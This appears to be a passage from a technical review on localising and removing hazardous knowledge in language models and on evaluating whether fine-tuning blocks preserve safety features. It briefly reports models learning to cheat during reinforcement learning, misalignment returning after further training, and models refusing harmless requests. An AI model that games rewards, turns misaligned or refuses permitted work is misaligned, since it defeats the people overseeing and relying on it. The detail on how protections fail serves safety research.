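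Ghosal and colleagues therefore let every story train a shared 70% of the MLP neurons and use the remaining 30% as *memorisation sinks*. Each story's identifier switches on the same subset of sinks whenever the story appears, while the other sinks stay off. The shared neurons start to memorise a repeated story too, but training on other stories partly overwrites this before the story returns. The story's own sinks are off for much of that time, so they retain more of it. Because any given sink is often off, the shared neurons also learn not to depend on it.

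This model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary one. Deleting the sinks raised its loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, the method closed at least half of the gap between memorised and new stories. It still worked when up to 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well when 50% were.

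These results are compatible with the success of Selective Gradient Masking. Shilov and colleagues switched off the removable part for some of the wanted examples, which discourages the kind of dependence that Ghosal and colleagues found. The rest of the model also had less to learn from their unwanted data, since Spanish stories are little help in predicting English. Masking hurt performance more when the subjects overlapped more, as biology and medicine do.

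Sharing more parameters can also make results worse. Shilov and colleagues tested a variant that masked only the first matrix of each MLP module, which they say closely resembles Memorization Sinks. It preserved more general knowledge than full masking but gave a worse trade-off between keeping that knowledge and removing biology. The variant left out the identifiers that switch sinks on and off, so it did not test the complete Memorization Sinks method.

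### Larger models and separate modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested the main follow-up, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small removable module to each MLP block for every restricted subject. Text on a subject always updates that subject's modules, but updates the shared parameters only with a set probability. The main tests on real data used a probability of 0.5, a compromise between strict masking and full sharing.

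Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured what fraction of an ordinary model's training would give the same loss on the removed subjects. When half of the training data had no labels, this fraction was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, so GRAM removed considerably more knowledge. GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering as the models grew, including after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subjects, though the two largest sizes had only one run each.

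When the data was completely labeled, Roland and colleagues matched GRAM's results with a simpler method, training a model without the restricted subjects and then adding a LoRA adapter for each one. GRAM did better when labels were missing. Several of its modules also worked well together, while combining adapters usually reduced performance. Roland and colleagues did not test whether instruction tuning or other later training would weaken the separation.

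*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal et al., 2026) describes a method that uses sparse masks to make many individual facts removable.

### Why timing may matter

Masks control where new updates go, but they don't move knowledge already stored in the model. In the earlier example, suppose ordinary training has already raised r, the retained part, to 0.9. Labelled examples can then raise f by only 0.1, and deleting f leaves 0.9 of the answer. When the same mask was active from the start, deleting f left only 0.05.

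Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, encountered this problem with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP modules, or experts. They added eight removable experts to every layer of Intern-S2, which had already been pretrained, and let text on hazardous biology update only those experts. The original model scored 83.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. After masked training and deletion of the new experts, it still scored 68.4%, keeping about three-quarters of its original lead over guessing.

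Training the router to send hazardous text to the new experts, and switching those experts off for ordinary text, lowered the score only to 64.3%. A further round of RMU lowered it to 29.6%. Most of the total drop therefore came from changing the parameters that remained after the deletion.

The new experts did help keep the score down during later fine-tuning. On another model, Qwen3.5, the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned with the experts in place and then deleted them, and to 63.0% when they fine-tuned without the experts. Someone who downloads the public version and trains it further would not have the experts, so 63.0% is the relevant figure for that case. It is still below the 78.3% for a model treated only with RMU.

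The most direct evidence on timing comes from Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six versions of the Wikipedia model and switched on Selective Gradient Masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The longer masking was on, the more the model's final activations separated biology from other subjects, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Ordinary unlearning methods also did less collateral damage in the models that separated biology more.

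However, a later start also meant fewer masked steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of duration. A fairer test would give every model the same number of masked steps and vary only when masking began. Wybitul and colleagues also kept the biology units in place, so they did not measure how cleanly deleting them would have worked.

Knowledge can also be hard to find and remove once a model has been trained. Ghosal and colleagues found that memorised strings of random tokens were fairly easy to remove after training, but that removing memorised natural stories did more damage to the model's general ability. They argue that ordinary training stores natural text using features the model also needs for language in general. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested several unlearning and localisation methods on models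 with up to 8 billion parameters, and none removed a capability both selectively and durably. In one set of tests, eight fine-tuning examples restored at least half of the lost performance.

These findings suggest why confining knowledge as it is learned may work better than shielding a feature afterwards. Someone who shields a feature has to find everything the behaviour depends on, and missing one component can undo the protection. Refusals broke down even when researchers froze selected weights, and misalignment returned despite a penalty on selected latents. With masks, the developer chooses in advance where the knowledge will go, and absorption can draw related, unlabelled knowledge into the same place.

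That comparison is an inference from different experiments. The masking studies mostly trained small models from scratch, removed knowledge of a subject and measured the loss on text. The shielding studies fine-tuned finished chat models and measured refusals or misaligned answers. None of these studies applied both approaches to the same model and behaviour. Knowledge of biology may also be easier to confine than a tendency to refuse, which has to work on requests about any subject.

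If timing does matter, the important point may be whether the knowledge or behaviour is new to the model, not whether pretraining has finished. *LACUNA* (2026) uses masks during continued pretraining to write personal details into known sets of weights, so that researchers can check whether unlearning methods target those weights. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used masks during reinforcement learning to collect newly learned cheating in a removable adapter. Deleting the adapter reduced or eliminated the cheating.

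## Checking whether protection held

A claim of protection can be judged by checking the weights, then the features, then the features' effects and the model's behaviour. Two final checks are for other features that have taken over the role of the protected ones, and for damage that appears only with more training. Most of these checks need comparison runs, so the comparison runs come first.

### Comparison runs

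The most important comparison is with an ordinary fine-tuning run on the same data with no block. Comparing the two models after the same number of steps isn't enough, because many blocks slow learning, and a model that has learned less has usually changed less.

The evaluator should save checkpoints throughout the unblocked run and compare models with equal task performance, because stopping that run early might work as well as blocking. Suppose that after 500 steps the unblocked model solves 70% of the task questions and answers 20% of harmful requests, while the blocked model solves 60% and answers 8%. If the unblocked model also answered 8% of harmful requests when it solved 60% of the questions, stopping it then would have given the same results as the block.

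The rule for choosing checkpoints can also affect the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint with the most accurate ordinary LoRA checkpoint, but the least harmful ordinary checkpoint might have given few harmful answers too. They also reported the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, which makes a fairer comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on science questions, that checkpoint was less accurate than ordinary LoRA (69.9% against 74.1%) and gave more harmful answers (6.7% against 3.6%).

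A second comparison run should block the same number of randomly chosen directions, because any restriction on training may reduce unwanted changes. Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions shared by the updates of several misaligned models. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541 on a log-probability scale. The same restriction on random directions lowered it by 0.149, so a little over a quarter of the benefit may have come from restricting the weights, regardless of which directions were chosen.

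A size-matched control should match more than the number of directions or latents, since most random latents are inactive anyway. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes stricter controls for removing parts of a vision model, which keep the size and position of the change and destroy only its relation to what the removed part computed. For a feature penalty, a comparable control would use random latents that are as active on the training text as the protected ones.

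Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and the adapter's starting values. Sampling more answers from one trained model doesn't replace these runs. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. This would be an important warning about such blocks if it held across seeds, but the experiment used only one seed per condition.

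### The weights

The evaluator first checks that the frozen weights are identical, bit for bit, to those in the original model. Under LoRA, W itself never changes, so the evaluator has to compare the combined matrix W + (α/r)BA. For gradient projection, the evaluator measures the share of the total weight change that lies along the protected directions, which should be close to zero. A feature penalty doesn't freeze any weights, but if its logged value stays at exactly zero for a whole run, the developer probably never connected it to the model.

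Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning catches faults such as weight decay on supposedly frozen weights and forgotten adapters. Identical weights show only that the developer applied the block correctly, because the inputs to those weights may still have changed.

### The protected features

Next, the evaluator runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out text and compares the activity of each protected feature. Both models should receive identical tokens, because otherwise a difference in activity may only reflect different answers. The text should include prompts that strongly activate the feature and prompts like those in the behavioural test. A penalty near zero on the training answers, as in the longer runs of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, doesn't show how the features behave on other text.

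An average over prompts can hide changes because a rise on one prompt can cancel a fall on another. The token position also matters. Cao and colleagues used probes and found the harm signal intact at the end of the request but much weaker where the answer begins.

Measures of whole activation vectors are too coarse for checking whether chosen features changed. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation vector from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is about 0.99 because both have the same large first component. A sparse autoencoder usually subtracts a constant vector before computing its latents. Suppose that constant is (10, 0, 0) and two latents each read one of the other components. Their activations then change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

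This may partly explain why latents diverged so much more than activations in the models that Chopra fine-tuned. Thresholds may also contribute, because a latent near its threshold can switch off after a tiny change in the activations. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much divergence to expect from this threshold effect alone.

The same problem affects centred kernel alignment, which compares how similar a set of examples are to one another in two models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports the maximum score of 1.0 for a model fine-tuned with an L2 penalty, although the overlap between the two models' autoencoder features was only 0.67.

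Latents are a finer measure if the original autoencoder still works on the fine-tuned model. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested this on six pairs of base and chat models. When autoencoders trained on the base models were applied to chat models reading conversations, the unexplained variance rose by 7–8%. About 5% came from the change of text and only 2–3% from the change of model.

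But Galichin and colleagues found that, at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (about 13–17% of all tokens), only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. These are the tokens where the models differed most, so the typical overlap is probably higher. Turning a base model into a chat model also usually takes much more training than a small fine-tuning run.

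The original autoencoder can fail completely on a fine-tuned model. In the CLIP experiments, it could no longer represent the activations of a model fine-tuned without a penalty. An evaluator should therefore measure reconstruction error on each fine-tuned model, though low error doesn't guarantee useful latents. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than those for base models, but the autoencoders for base models were far better at detecting AI-written text.

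Training a new autoencoder on the fine-tuned model makes comparison harder, because two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn largely different latents. A linear probe fitted to the original model gives a second measurement that doesn't depend on an autoencoder.

This check detects leakage. If the features haven't moved, compensation is still possible.

### The features' effect

After fine-tuning, a latent can stay as active as before even if its meaning has changed or later layers have stopped responding to it. To detect this, the evaluator steers the latent at several strengths in the original and fine-tuned models, then removes it from both, and compares the effects on behaviour. If the latent still works as before, the two models should respond in the same way at every strength.

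The same result counts against a claim that a harmful tendency is gone. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the reckless persona, then added the persona's direction back at increasing strengths. The preference for misaligned answers returned at a strength of 0.15, the same strength at which it appeared in the unedited model, and then rose slightly faster than it did there. If the edit had removed the persona, bringing it back should have taken a higher strength.

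Removal tests can underestimate a feature's importance because of *self-repair*, in which later components make up for a removed one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happens within a single forward pass while the weights stay fixed, unlike compensation that develops during training.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a clear case in the small language model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help produce that name. Removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

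*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text. If an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, and dividing by a smaller length amplifies everything that remains. Neurons that normally counteract the head also make up for part of its effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 example to two attention heads that suppress names in this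 way.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this standing opposition explains self-repair in general, so no backup has to switch on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four chat models, where one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. They varied the signal λ in those neurons from its normal value (1) through zero to the opposite answer (−1), and measured how much each later component r supported the correct answer:

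E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component with a negative γ_r opposes the signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at strengths in between with a median error of 9% of the response range.

A component that switched on only after the signal was gone would not produce a straight line, so the line is good evidence against dormant backups in that task. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity. In the GPT-2 example, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

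Self-repair matters for this check because fine-tuning can change it. If training silenced the opposing neuron in the example above, removing the head would lower the logit by 1 instead of 0.3. The head would look about three times as important, although neither its activity nor its weights had changed. So if removing a feature has a different effect after fine-tuning, something in the model has changed, but not necessarily the feature.

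If steering and removing the feature have the same effects as before, the feature can still control the behaviour. But another pathway may now outweigh it, as happened in the toy model of refusal when the compliance score rose.

### The behaviour

Only a behavioural test shows whether the model still refuses harmful requests or avoids malicious answers. A safety score alone can mislead, because an incoherent model may score as dangerous and a model that refuses everything scores as safe.

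Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, which they trained on multiple-choice science questions, show how large the first error can be. The judge marked 48.7% of the ordinary LoRA model's answers to safety prompts as harmful, compared with 4.5% for SafeLoRA, which was only two percentage points less accurate on the task. Some of this 44-point improvement came from more coherent answers rather than safer ones. Multiple-choice training produced the single-letter answers that the judge mistook for unsafe ones, and SafeLoRA reduced this incoherence.

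Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers beside every safety score. They calculated perplexity with GPT-2, and a high value suggests incoherent text. They argue that safety results are meaningful only when researchers also measure what the model can do.

Excluding incoherent answers can create the opposite error. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. When he steered the original model very strongly, the measured misalignment rate fell because many of its answers were incoherent, but 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. An evaluator should report the misalignment rate among all answers and among coherent ones.

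To detect excessive refusal, the test should include harmless requests that look harmful, such as the 250 in the public XSTest set. It should also score how harmful the answers are, in addition to measuring refusal rates, because a model can answer a dangerous question safely without refusing it. Over five passes of training on Alpaca, for example, Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful requests but gave fewer harmful answers.

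The prompts should also include some that resemble the training data. Nadaf's edited model again favoured misaligned answers when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, which a test using only ordinary questions would have missed.

### How many prompts are enough

A result of zero failures does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures on n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

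p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 29 prompts that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used, p is 0.098, so a model with no failures on that test could fail on almost 10% of similar prompts. A single failure would raise the limit to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. With no failures, a shortcut that medical researchers call the rule of three estimates the limit as 3/n, or 10.3% for 29 prompts. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions this rule among methods for safety claims based on no observed harm.

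The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work when there are zero failures. It multiplies a constant by √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials, so the margin is zero however small n is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

Sampling many answers to each prompt helps less than it seems to, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In Nadaf's unblocked model, the misalignment rate ranged from zero on some prompts to nearly half on others. Nadaf therefore treats the prompt as the unit in his statistics. His blocked model had no failures on 83 prompts, which gives an upper limit of 3.5% on the failure rate when each prompt counts once. If 2,100 independent answers contained no failures, the limit would be 0.14%.

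All these limits apply only to prompts and settings like those tested. One such setting is temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), sampling produced no harmful answers at one temperature and four at another.

### Features that have taken over

If the behaviour has changed but the protected features have not, the evaluator repeats the original selection procedure on the fine-tuned model, considering every candidate feature again. This may find what now controls the behaviour, whereas measuring only the originally selected features would miss any new ones.

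In a study of refusals in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues found that such a list can change substantially. They ranked the latents of one autoencoder by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only five latents were in the top 64 for both the base model and the chat model. They then combined each list into a single direction and removed it from the chat model. Removing the chat model's direction cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to about 70%. The important latents were already in the autoencoder, but searching the base model would have missed most of them.

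Researchers can also search with a *crosscoder*. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as learning one shared set of latents for the original and fine-tuned models, so that researchers can track how each concept changes.

Gong and colleagues' method looks specifically for backups. With S for a set of components already identified, each other component u receives the score

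effect of removing u after removing S − effect of removing u with S in place

A backup scores highly because it matters much more once S is removed. In the GPT-2 example, this method scored a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model did so 67% of the time. When Gong and colleagues replaced S with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell from 94% to 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the heads in S specifically. Running this search before fine-tuning could reveal pathways that the block should also cover.

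New features that control the behavior after fine-tuning are evidence of compensation, but their scores need a baseline, such as the scores of the features ranked just below the chosen ones in the original search. Finding no new features is only weak evidence against compensation, because a search usually covers one layer and tests latents one at a time.

### More training

Finally, the evaluator continues the blocked run well beyond its planned length and repeats the measurements at several checkpoints. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's block looked successful after one pass, but misalignment returned after more passes. In Chopra's experiment on sentence reasoning, the similarity between latents at layer 22 fell from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000 and was still falling.

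Damage can also fade during training, as it did in many of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models, so the evaluator should test intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one. If other people will fine-tune the model again, the evaluator should also train it further with the block switched off. A block that passes these tests may still fail with different data or a higher learning rate.

### Reading the results together

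The table assumes that the weights passed the first check. If they did not, the other results describe a faulty run.

| Protected feature on held-out prompts | Effect of steering or removal | Behaviour | Other evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same or different | Changed | Model learned the task | Leakage |
| Changed | Same or different | Kept | Model learned the task | Leakage that has not affected the behaviour so far |
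| Unchanged | Different | Changed | Model learned the task | Compensation in later layers, or a latent that changed meaning |
| Unchanged | Same | Changed | Fresh search finds new controlling features | Compensation through another pathway |
| Unchanged | Same | Kept | Unblocked model is equally safe at the same task performance | Weak learning |
| Unchanged | Same | Kept | Matched random block works equally well | A general effect of restricting training |
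| Same or different | Same or different | Few harmful answers | Answers are incoherent, or the model refuses harmless requests | Damage to the model |
| Unchanged | Same | Kept, with coherent answers and normal refusal rates | Matched unblocked and random-block runs do worse, across several seeds and with longer training | Real protection under the conditions tested |
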